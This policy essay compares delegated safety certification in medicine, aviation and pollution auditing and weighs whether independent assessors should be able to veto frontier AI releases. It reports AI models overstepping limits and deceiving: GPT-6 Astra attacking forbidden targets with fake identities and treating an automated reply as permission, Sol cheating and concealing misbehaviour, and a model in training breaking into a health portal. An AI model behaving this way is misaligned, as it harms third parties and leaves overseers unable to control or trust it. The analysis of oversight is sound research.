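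The 510(k) route resembles the reasoning of the hypothetical reviewer who approved GPT-6 Astra because it misbehaved less often than the model already in use. Comparison is quick, but it shows that a new product is safe only if the older one was, and small differences can build up. Suppose reviewers can't detect a 5 per cent rise in a device's failure rate, and each new device is 5 per cent worse than the one it is compared with. After 10 generations the failure rate will be about 1.6 times the original (1.05¹⁰), even though every device passed. Because equivalence to an older device does not establish that either is safe, the US Institute of Medicine advised the FDA in 2011 to replace the route for moderate-risk devices, but the FDA kept it.

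The American version of DePuy's ASR hip implant reached the market through 510(k) clearance, without a clinical trial. DePuy recalled the ASR range in 2010 because too many patients needed repeat surgery. By then, about 93,000 people worldwide had received an ASR implant.

Since the late 1990s, makers of some lower-risk devices have been able to pay an accredited private firm to review a 510(k) application. The firm sends the FDA a recommendation, and the FDA makes the final decision, normally within 30 days. This saves the agency some work, unless officials don't trust the firm and have to repeat its review.

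### Europe's notified bodies and the PIP scandal

In Europe, makers of medium- and high-risk medical devices need a certificate from a notified body before they can sell them. A notified body is an organisation, usually a private company, that a national government has designated to assess devices. The manufacturer chooses the notified body and pays its fees, so one that gains a reputation for strictness may lose customers to a more lenient one.

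Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, made breast implants under certificates from the German notified body TÜV Rheinland. From about 2001, PIP filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the gel it had declared. TÜV Rheinland reviewed PIP's documents and quality system and visited the factory. But it announced its visits in advance, and employees hid the evidence. French officials uncovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported unusually many ruptures. By then, several hundred thousand women around the world had received PIP implants. In 2013, a French court sentenced the company's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison.

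The PIP case differs from the 737 MAX because PIP deliberately deceived its certifier about what it was selling. A document review can't detect that a product differs from its documents. A government inspector might also have missed the fraud on an announced visit, although the FDA had inspected the same factory in 2000 and warned PIP about how it made a different, saline-filled implant.

Victims then sued TÜV Rheinland. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, claimed €40,000, arguing that the firm should have inspected the factory without notice or examined PIP's purchase records, which would have revealed the wrong silicone. In February 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. They had to take all necessary steps only once they had evidence that a device might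 not comply. The court accepted that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but left national law to decide whether patients could claim damages from them. Schmitt lost her case in Germany. In France, after years of conflicting judgments, a Paris appeal court found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

Under the ruling on Schmitt's claim, a notified body had to investigate if it had warning signs, but it could miss those signs by not investigating. The EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation dealt with this by requiring notified bodies to conduct surprise audits of manufacturers at least once every five years. Notified bodies must also test samples of products, and they must reapply for their status and be examined by experts from other countries and the European Commission. For some of the riskiest devices, an independent expert panel can comment on the notified body's assessment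 of the clinical evidence.

Europe had too few qualified certifiers to carry out the stricter checks. Only about 20 notified bodies had qualified when the regulation began to apply in May 2021. Queues formed and hospitals risked losing useful devices, so in 2023 the EU extended the deadlines for older devices to 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk. A country that required outside certification of every frontier model could face the same shortage.

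### The FDA's trial of certifying companies

Software makers change their products far more often than makers of hip implants do. In 2017 the FDA therefore began a pilot to test whether it could assess companies instead of fully reviewing every product. Nine companies took part, including Apple, Samsung, Roche and Verily. The FDA would examine each company's record in areas such as product quality, patient safety and cybersecurity. A company that did well could release some software after a shorter review, or none, and would share data on how the software performed in use.

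In September 2022 the FDA concluded that it could not practically run such a scheme under its existing legal powers and a new approach would need legislation. Few products had gone through the pilot, and the FDA could not make companies supply all the data it wanted. The pilot therefore did not establish whether a good assessment of a company predicts that its next product will be safe.

Like self-certification, AI safety frameworks rely on outsiders trusting a company's process. Boeing had an approved manual, experienced engineers and a long safety record when it designed MCAS. Congress took a more cautious approach to medical software in December 2022, when it let the FDA approve a plan for specified future changes along with the original device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, but needs a new review for anything outside the plan. An AI regulator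 could treat small updates this way, though a new frontier model would be hard to describe in advance.

### Which of the conditions exist for AI

These cases suggest that delegation works when the standard comes from outside the company, the regulator understands the product, the staff who sign off can safely refuse, somebody collects data on failures, and an authority can stop the product's use. The evidence comes from only a few industries and some well-documented failures, so we can't conclude that every condition is essential.

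AI largely lacks an outside standard. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but lets them choose their own thresholds. Regulators can set bad standards too, as the FAA did with the four-second assumption. But because the FAA had written that assumption down as a number, the panel could find and criticise it, which nobody can do with a phrase as vague as "sufficiently minimize".

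Governments have some of the necessary expertise. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute caught GPT-6 Astra overstepping in an exercise the institute had built. But the institute tests models and does not certify them. An authority can delegate only decisions it has the power to make, so a government would need the power to decide whether a model is released before it could delegate part of that decision to developers, with conditions.

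No AI company employee approves work on a regulator's behalf, as members of Boeing's unit do. California's whistleblower protections are a start, but they don't require safety staff to tell an official about a worrying test result. Boeing's staff kept quiet about MCAS even though they had a formal role. A similar scheme for AI would need both to require staff to report doubts during development and to give them a direct way to contact someone outside the company.

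California and the European Union require developers to report serious incidents, but the data will be harder to use than aviation's. A plane crash is impossible to miss, investigators can recover flight recorders, and airlines count their flights, so regulators can calculate an accident rate. An AI failure can be hard to trace to its source, as the Hugging Face attack was. Nobody publishes a count of the tasks that AI agents perform across the industry, so even a complete list of incidents would not show whether the failure rate per task was rising or falling.

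A developer can stop the use of a model that runs on its own computers more easily than an aircraft maker can stop the use of a plane, because the developer can switch the model off for every customer at once. Open-weight models are more like implants. In December 2011 the French government advised about 30,000 women to have their PIP breast implants removed, and each removal required an operation. Surgeons' records helped identify those women, but nobody has a complete list of who has copies of an open-weight model.

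## Should independent assessors be able to stop a release?

Independent assessors test many frontier models before release, but none is known to have the power to block a release. Their findings are advisory, meaning they inform the developer's decision. A binding finding would block a release, by law or by contract, until the developer had resolved the problem it identified.

Better information alone may not change a developer's decision. In the earlier worked example, a developer told by an assessor that the chance of failure was 10 per cent would still expect to profit from release, although everyone together would expect to lose. A veto would prevent such a release, provided that the assessor has good evidence and doesn't depend on the company it is judging.

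### What developers give assessors

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows roughly what a well-connected assessor gets. METR (2026) received the finished model, a version without its guardrails, the model's raw reasoning and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire about risk. But Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found that outside evaluators often have limited access to the model, little information about it and not much time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define it. Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra. By contrast, one employee from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, had three weeks to attack OpenAI's internal monitoring system, and they found several new weaknesses, according to METR.

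Assessors are funded in different ways. The UK's AISI is part of the government. METR takes no payment for risk assessments, though companies give it access and free use of their models. By August 2026, it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers to pay all its outside assessors and never makes payment depend on the result, though some decline the money.

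The contract excerpts in the same post matter more than the fees. Assessors must get OpenAI's approval before publishing their work, and the outputs of any unreleased model count as confidential. An assessor that finds something alarming therefore needs OpenAI's written permission to warn the public in time to affect the release. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check its report on Sol only for confidential material, and none of METR's conclusions changed. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on private information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

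An adverse finding can still influence a developer. In 2025 Apollo advised Anthropic against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4 because it deceived and schemed too readily. Anthropic published the advice in the model's system card and released a later version. Before OpenAI published the open-weight model gpt-oss, outside reviewers criticised its method for estimating how dangerous the model could become if someone retrained it. OpenAI changed the method in response to some suggestions and published its reasons for rejecting the rest.

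Other reviews arrive too late to affect a release. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 and expected Anthropic to revise the public version in response. Correcting the safety argument is useful, but customers had already been using the model for about three months.

### GPT-6 Astra, from test to release

AISI tested Astra before its public release, in a simulation and with the filters that normally block hacking switched off. The institute gave the model a security exercise and checked whether it stayed within the permitted targets. Astra completed an attack on simulated outside software projects in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). During the attacks, it invented identities to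 deceive developers and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews.

Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Even after AISI rewrote the instructions to put everything beyond the listed local systems out of bounds, Astra occasionally completed an attack.

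OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. Within a week, the security company Socket publicly discussed some of AISI's results in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. AISI published its own account on 28 September, 25 days after the launch. The 29.2 per cent in that account is well above the figure mentioned earlier, 12 per cent of runs (60 of 499) with malicious actions, but nobody can compare the two without knowing how the instructions and scoring differed.

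The case is good evidence for having outside assessors, because AISI's exercise produced a failure that OpenAI's own test had not.

AISI's test is weaker evidence for giving those assessors a veto. The main limitation, which AISI acknowledged, is that Astra may have acted differently because it detected signs of a simulation. AISI concluded only that such behaviour was possible outside one. It had also tested the model without OpenAI's standard safeguards, which it noted are designed to block these attacks, while OpenAI was deciding whether to sell the model with them. A law that made such findings binding would have to specify whether assessors must judge a model with or without its safeguards.

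According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI had already been selling its next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, for two weeks when AISI reported its test results on 1 December. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra had both taken over a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run, while Sol had failed every time (Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026)). OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that customers get stricter safeguards.

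### Embedded evaluators

Tests of a finished model can miss a problem that began in training. METR saw Sol cheat and conceal misbehaviour, but was partly reassured because OpenAI's monitors had detected the incidents and OpenAI had shared them. A later model that misbehaved less might be better aligned, or it might have learned to avoid the monitors. METR doubts that any conventional test before release can show which is true, because that requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

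The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 are meant to have that access. Anthropic first named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, reported that Anthropic would pay for the work directly and that the two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

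Anthropic's arrangement with METR is more independent. Since October, six METR employees have had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, except to customer data, legally privileged material and the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require narrow redactions, but METR can dispute them publicly without revealing the redacted material, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. SecureBio, a nonprofit that reviews the company's work on biological and chemical weapons, has less freedom: it is in the lowest of three tiers and needs approval to publish.

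OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The blogger thezvi reviewed the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcoming the choice of partners but concluding that OpenAI had not kept its promise of employee-like access. Apollo has six people inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether training encouraged models to work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. METR is studying misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a narrower task than it had proposed. Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. None of the four is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety framework.

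The publication terms are better than those in the old contracts. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals weaken its conclusions. If Apollo can't independently confirm something it learns from an employee, it may publish the information only if OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal.

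It is less certain whether employees will talk to assessors. In October OpenAI fired three people for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and that OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to engage with third parties. If he is right, wider formal access will give assessors less information than it seems to offer.

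### The Gujarat experiment

Many of these disputes are mainly about who chooses the assessor and who pays. Economists have tested the effect of changing both, though in a very different industry.

In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants with high potential to pollute had to choose and pay a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test new rules for two years on a randomly chosen half of 473 plants. The researchers assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. Engineers then repeated a random sample of the measurements. In the second year, auditors whose figures matched the repeats earned more.

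Under the old rules, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit, while repeat measurements often put them above it. About 29 per cent of readings falsely showed a plant complying. The new rules cut these false reports by about 80 per cent. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come just from using better auditors. The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (about a fifth of the typical spread between plants), and the worst polluters made the biggest cuts.

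Because the researchers introduced the changes together, the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. It is still unusually strong evidence that when companies choose and pay their own auditors, the auditors will skew their results in the companies' favor, and that different incentives can largely prevent this.

AI companies could copy the payment system fairly easily, with each developer paying a levy into a fund that pays whoever does the assessment. Random assignment is harder to copy. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and plenty of auditors who could all take the same measurement, but only a few organisations can test a frontier model, and they specialise, so a biosecurity group can't stand in for one that studies deception. Developers would also have to open their systems to an assessor they had not chosen, and they have some reason to worry about security. METR disclosed in August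 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

Back-checks, in which a second team repeats an assessor's measurements, would transfer least well to AI. An engineer who measures the same chimney a week later should get a similar number, so a large gap suggests a false report. Honest AI assessors, however, can get very different results. METR tried to estimate how long skilled humans need for the software tasks that Sol can complete half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted Sol's cheating as failure, more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours when it discarded those attempts. A second team could catch an assessor that had invented results or hidden a bad one, but it could not tell which of the three methods was right.

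Gujarat also had a legal limit and a regulator that could punish plants for exceeding it, so an honest report had consequences there, while an honest report on an AI model may have none.

### Four designs, applied to Astra

Testing is currently advisory, and it did not stop Astra's release. The best feature of this system is that developers cooperate with it, since a bad result can at most embarrass them. But the system is limited because developers can also decline testing, as Anthropic did when it withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI.

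Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. From January 2028, frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). A compliance auditor checks whether the company did what it was supposed to do. Such an auditor might have found that OpenAI skipped a required review of Astra, but would have had no grounds to object to the level of risk if OpenAI had followed its framework. The developer also commissions the audit, as the plants did in Gujarat.

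Good audits could still uncover a lot. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) set out four levels of assurance. The lowest is the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. They judge the top two levels not yet feasible. They also want auditors to disclose financial ties, observe a waiting period before moving to or from the AI industry, and work under standard terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor.

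The third design gives private firms more of the regulating. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describe it in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set target outcomes and license private regulators, and every developer would have to hire one. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better ways of meeting the targets, and any that missed them would lose its licence. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, makes a related case for private verification in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*. He doubts that a single licensing agency could cover every risk from such a general technology, and expects both the industry and its opponents to put political pressure on the agency.

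Two California bills introduced in 2025 contain parts of this idea. SB 813, as introduced, would let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify developers. Certified developers would gain a defence against some lawsuits over injury and property damage. AB 1405 would regulate auditors through a state register and a way to report misconduct. Under SB 813, OpenAI could have sold Astra without a certificate and accepted the greater legal risk.

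Regulatory markets work best when the government can see results. If one private regulator's clients had ten times as many accidents as another's, officials would know which licence to withdraw. But if a catastrophe might happen only once in 50 years, a lax regulator and a strict one would both have perfect records for a long time, and the lax one would have more customers. Europe's notified bodies faced the same problem.

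Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed the fourth design in July 2026. He wants a standards body modelled on Finra, the industry-funded organisation that polices American brokers under government supervision. AI companies would pay for it, and independent experts would hold most of the seats on its board. At first, developers would voluntarily share models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. TechCentral reported that the chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI reacted favourably, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei preferred a federal agency with the power to block unsafe models.

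Of the four, only this one might have stopped Astra, and only in its later, compulsory stage. It would also solve part of the Gujarat problem, because a developer unhappy with a single common body could not switch to another. But the whole industry would pay that body and could press it to be lenient with everyone. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, objected to the voluntary stage, arguing that comparable international bodies worked only because countries that ignored them faced real penalties.

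### How often would a veto be wrong?

The most common objection to binding findings is that the tests aren't good enough. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to ensure that results "tell us much outside of the specific settings" of a test. Tests also become outdated quickly. AISI had expected to use its simulated company network for months, but the first models it tried got through.

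A test that is often wrong can still be worth using to block releases. Suppose that 10 of every 100 models are dangerous, and a test catches 8 of them but also wrongly fails 18 of the 90 safe ones, so most of its 26 vetoes are mistakes. Suppose also, as in the earlier example, that each model brings $3 billion in benefits, and that a dangerous one has a 20 per cent chance of causing a $100 billion loss. Stopping a dangerous model saves $17 billion on average ($20 billion in expected losses minus $3 billion in benefits). The 8 correct vetoes therefore save $136 billion, while the 18 mistaken ones forfeit $54 billion, leaving society with a net gain of $82 billion.

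A second test could improve on that. Anthropic's *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024) suggested a fast automated test that errs towards flagging models, followed by a more thorough one, probably led by human experts, for models that fail. If the second test cleared 15 of the 18 safe models and wrongly cleared one of the 8 dangerous ones, the net gain would rise to $110 billion, even though one additional dangerous model would be released.

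But nobody knows these error rates for alignment. Researchers could estimate them only by comparing test results with how models later behaved, and there have been few frontier models and no agreed count of their failures. If only 1 model in 100 were dangerous, the same first test would do more harm than good.

A veto could also make assessments less reliable. If any visible misbehaviour blocked a release, developers would have a strong reason to train it away, and they might end up with models that hide it better. METR would then lose the visible warning signs it found reassuring in Sol. This objection applies most when a release depends on passing a known test. Developers would find it harder to game an assessor that can examine training and design tests they haven't seen.

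Compulsory testing could itself put people at risk, because models can take harmful actions during tests. In August 2026, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* reported that AISI had documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's Sol. AISI's own account described sustained action against real people and organisations during a routine test. A law that required several assessors to test every frontier model would have to ensure that each assessor could contain the model.

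### Access, capture and accountability

Developers currently choose which assessors get access to their systems. If an assessor could block a release, a company would have good reason to pick a lenient one, share less information, or stop cooperating. Binding findings would therefore work only if developers had to grant access, which in practice means a law. A private contract could give an assessor a veto, but the developer could decline to renew it.

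Advisory assessors can be captured too, since they depend on developers for access and sometimes for money. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before engaging it as an assessor, and that Goodfire had turned the idea down. A company would gain more from influencing an assessor with a veto, because that assessor could delay its product.

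If an assessor approves a model that later causes a disaster, everyone will know, but if it blocks a safe one, the patients or businesses the model would have helped may never find out. An assessor blamed only for the first kind of error will tend to be too strict, just as a developer that bears only part of the harm it causes tends to be too lax. METR, for example, answers to its board and its donors, and its expertise doesn't give it the right to decide for millions of people that they must wait for a product or live with its risks.

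Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit that could remove an auditor's accreditation. Its standards would need government approval. This would discipline bad assessors over time, but a company facing a wrong veto needs an answer within days or weeks. It would be quicker to let an assessor impose a short hold that lapses unless a public authority confirms it. The assessor would have to publish its reasons, the developer could challenge them, and an official or judge would take responsibility for any longer delay. Anthropic's draft bill already divides the work between evaluator and court in a similar way.

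Some findings could be made binding sooner than others. An assessor can be confident that a developer refused access, skipped a promised test or left a required safeguard switched off, and a hold on those grounds doesn't require predicting how the model will behave in the world. AISI's result on Astra, by contrast, was serious enough to justify asking OpenAI to show that its safeguards would stop the same behaviour, but too uncertain to prove that they would not.

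## What power do governments have over a release?

An assessor needs the backing of a public authority to hold back a release, and few governments have one with that power. China reviews many AI services before the public can use them. The European Union can order a model off the market. California and New York can fine a developer that hides risks or breaks its own safety framework, but their frontier AI laws don't let them ban a model. Congress has not passed a law giving a federal agency power over frontier releases.

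| Regime | Who sets the deployment bar | Approval before release | Power to stop or reverse a release | Alignment failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The developer, though the Commission can challenge it | No | Yes | Covered, as loss of control |
| California's SB 53 | The developer | No | No | Covered |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The developer | No | No | Covered |
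| White House Accord (voluntary) | The developer | No | No | Left to each company's controls |
| China's generative AI rules | The state | Yes, for many public services | Yes | Barely covered; the tests mostly concern content |
| Australia's plan | Undecided | None announced | None announced | Probably covered |

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes this risk in any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a count of the arithmetic involved. Developers must assess and reduce the risk, but they don't need permission to release. The European Commission can then intervene in stages:

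1. Under Article 91, it can demand documents and information.
2. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model or appoint experts to do so, if the documents don't settle whether the developer is complying or if it is investigating a systemic risk. It can ask for the source code.
3. Under Article 93, it can request that the developer meet its obligations, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A request to reduce a risk requires an evaluation that raised "serious and substantiated concern".
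4. Under Article 101, it can fine a developer that does not comply up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission can also negotiate first, and make a developer's promises binding instead of restricting the model.

The Act doesn't specify how much systemic risk is too much. Its Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to compliance, lets developers write their own criteria for acceptable risk. They must justify these criteria, include a safety margin, and proceed only if the model meets the criteria. The Code requires them to consider loss of control alongside cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so it covers risks from a model's own behavior as well as from misuse.

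The Commission therefore has a strong power to stop a model but no numerical threshold to enforce. If it thought a developer's criteria were too lax, it would have to argue that they were inadequate or that the model raised a serious concern. An investigation could also take longer than the few months before the developer replaces the model.

### California, New York and the White House

California's SB 53 makes large developers publish and follow a safety framework. It also requires a report on each new frontier model at its release. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading the control of its developer or user. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can count as an incident even if it hurts nobody.

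The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.1 per cent of the $1 billion that the developer in the earlier example earns from a release. A European fine could reach €600 million for a developer with €20 billion in turnover. More importantly, a Californian developer that describes its risks honestly and follows its own framework can release a dangerous model without violating SB 53.

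New York's legislature went further in June 2025, when it passed a version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on the understanding that legislators would amend it. The amendments brought most of the text close to California's and removed the ban. California's legislature had passed a similar ban in 2024 as part of SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

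Courts would have enforced New York's ban, and developers would not have needed approval before release. The attorney general would have had to persuade a judge that a risk was unreasonable, much as a plaintiff does in a negligence case. Developers would have lost the final say on how safe a model had to be for deployment, without knowing exactly what standard a court would apply. In a case about GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI could have shown that the model drew fewer severe flags than its predecessor, and the state could have shown that the model attacked forbidden targets in the AI Security Institute's tests. The judge would have had to decide which evidence mattered.

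At the federal level, Executive Order 14409 relies on voluntary testing. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord has no legal force, so a company could release a model against its auditor's advice without breaking the law, though it might be breaking a promise.

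### China's tests before launch

China comes closest to requiring a licence. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. In practice, officials review the service before launch. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had completed the process. Officials can also suspend a service that breaks the rules.

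China's government is the only one in the table that sets numerical thresholds. Under the technical standard for these assessments, testers sample at least 1,000 questions from a larger bank, and at least 90 per cent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5 per cent of a set it should answer.

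These tests mostly check what a chatbot tells people, including whether it contradicts the state's official values. They reveal little about whether an AI agent will stay within its limits. A government-backed framework from September 2025 discusses loss of control, but only as guidance. The Interim Measures also exempt systems that a company doesn't offer to the Chinese public, so they would not cover a model that broke out during internal testing, as OpenAI's did.

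China's experience shows that officials can approve AI services in advance, and in large numbers, once they have decided which answers they want. It is much weaker evidence that they could approve services based on alignment, because there is no agreed test for it.

### Australia's plan

Australia's plan followed an alignment failure. In June 2026, an OpenAI model in training bypassed its safeguards and broke into a government health statistics portal. OpenAI did not tell the government until September, when it emailed a generic inbox that staff check once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026).

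On 10 November the Australian government announced plans for legislation that would require frontier developers operating in the country to secure their models throughout development, manage serious risks, publish safety frameworks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents rapidly and respond to updated standards. A new regulator would enforce these duties, and the country's AI Safety Institute would assess the models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. None of the six duties requires a developer to get approval before a release. The law firm Piper Alderman points out in *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) that the government has yet to define a frontier company, a serious risk or a reportable incident.

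A review of the break-in recommended considering tougher measures, and the government accepted its recommendations. One measure is a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that develop a model and don't take reasonable steps to stop it doing harm (Mayger, 2026, *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies*). Serious crimes usually require a guilty state of mind, which is hard to establish when an agent hacks a website that nobody told it to attack. This offence would instead focus on what the company failed to do.

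The threat of prosecution could also make companies slower to report, and Australia has already waited three months for one disclosure. A parliamentary committee advised the government to expand "limited use" protections, which restrict how authorities can use information that a company volunteers. The November announcement did not mention these protections, although the government has agreed to explore something similar.

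### Britain's *Guardrails for growth*

Britain's AI Security Institute is one of the most capable government testers, but it has no statutory power. Regulators cannot test AI systems before release or block releases that pose unacceptable risks, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (September 2026).

Two months later the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in British law. Five concern checks before a release. Britain lacks definitions of unacceptable harm, a legal right of access to models, independent verification of developers' claims, adequate controls on training and internal use, and compulsory safety assessments. The other five mostly concern what happens when something goes wrong. Britain has no compulsory reporting of incidents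 and near misses, no power to halt unsafe development or deployment, too few safeguards for irreversible releases, poor routes to redress, and weak protection for whistleblowers.

A House of Commons select committee has proposed dividing the release decision among three bodies, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Ministers, who answer to Parliament, would decide which risks society should accept. The AI Security Institute would supply technical evidence. A separate regulator would enforce the limits, with powers to pause high-risk training, delay or prohibit a deployment, and suspend a service. A material change in a system's abilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment.

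This arrangement treats the deployment bar as a value judgement and has ministers, whom voters can remove, make it. The Institute also doesn't have to defend a threshold it has no mandate to choose. But a minister who wants economic growth has a reason to set a lax bar, since the committee calculates that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. A minister could also avoid blame by setting a vague bar, which would leave the real decision to the regulator or the developer.

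The committee can recommend a law but cannot pass one. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that elected governments must shape AI's future. He called for an international agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027, and offered developers the Institute's help with evaluations, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The committee had already warned that seeking an international agreement must not delay safeguards at home.

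### What OpenAI and Anthropic asked for

In June 2026 two leading developers published proposals for American law that disagreed about whether a government should be able to block a release. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would require developers to submit the most capable models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, for evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not "approve or block deployments". The developer would publish the findings and its response, then decide whether to deploy. If CAISI missed its deadline, even for lack of staff, the developer could deploy without penalty.

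OpenAI argues that democratic processes should determine the pace of AI, and that a strong governance system needs several sources of expertise instead of one gatekeeper. Under its blueprint, elected representatives would write the general rules, and the company would decide on each release. The blueprint's one firm consequence is that federal agencies could not use a frontier system unless it had gone through a recognised safety evaluation.

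An adverse finding from CAISI might still embarrass a developer into waiting. But *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology that borrows OpenAI's title, concludes that an evaluator that can't withhold permission doesn't really control whether a model is released. Developers would still face liability for severe harm, but paying damages after a catastrophe doesn't undo it. Khan also objects to granting permission automatically when CAISI misses a deadline, because this makes the system weakest when CAISI is busiest. She suggests a time-limited extension instead.

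Eight days after OpenAI published its blueprint, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for mandatory testing of frontier models by a qualified third party. Amodei based his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration and wanted government to be able to block or reverse a release. This power would cover four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

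In its accompanying Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) was more tentative and offered a range of options. In one, an agency could act on any of four grounds:

- The developer had not completed or published the required reports and evaluations.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's or evaluator's assessment found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with safeguards in place.

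The agency could seek fines, a ban on deploying further models until the developer fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. To prevent abuse, legislators could require the agency to go through a court and to hold equally capable models to the same standard, and could forbid it to act on its own view of the risk.

The two proposals would have applied differently to GPT-6 Astra. Under OpenAI's proposal, the company could have read an alarming federal report, published a reply and released the model on the same day. Under Anthropic's, an agency might have had grounds to act if OpenAI had no fuller evaluation than Apollo Research's three days of testing. The AI Security Institute's result would have been less useful because it came from a version without the usual filters, and the fourth ground concerns models with their safeguards on.

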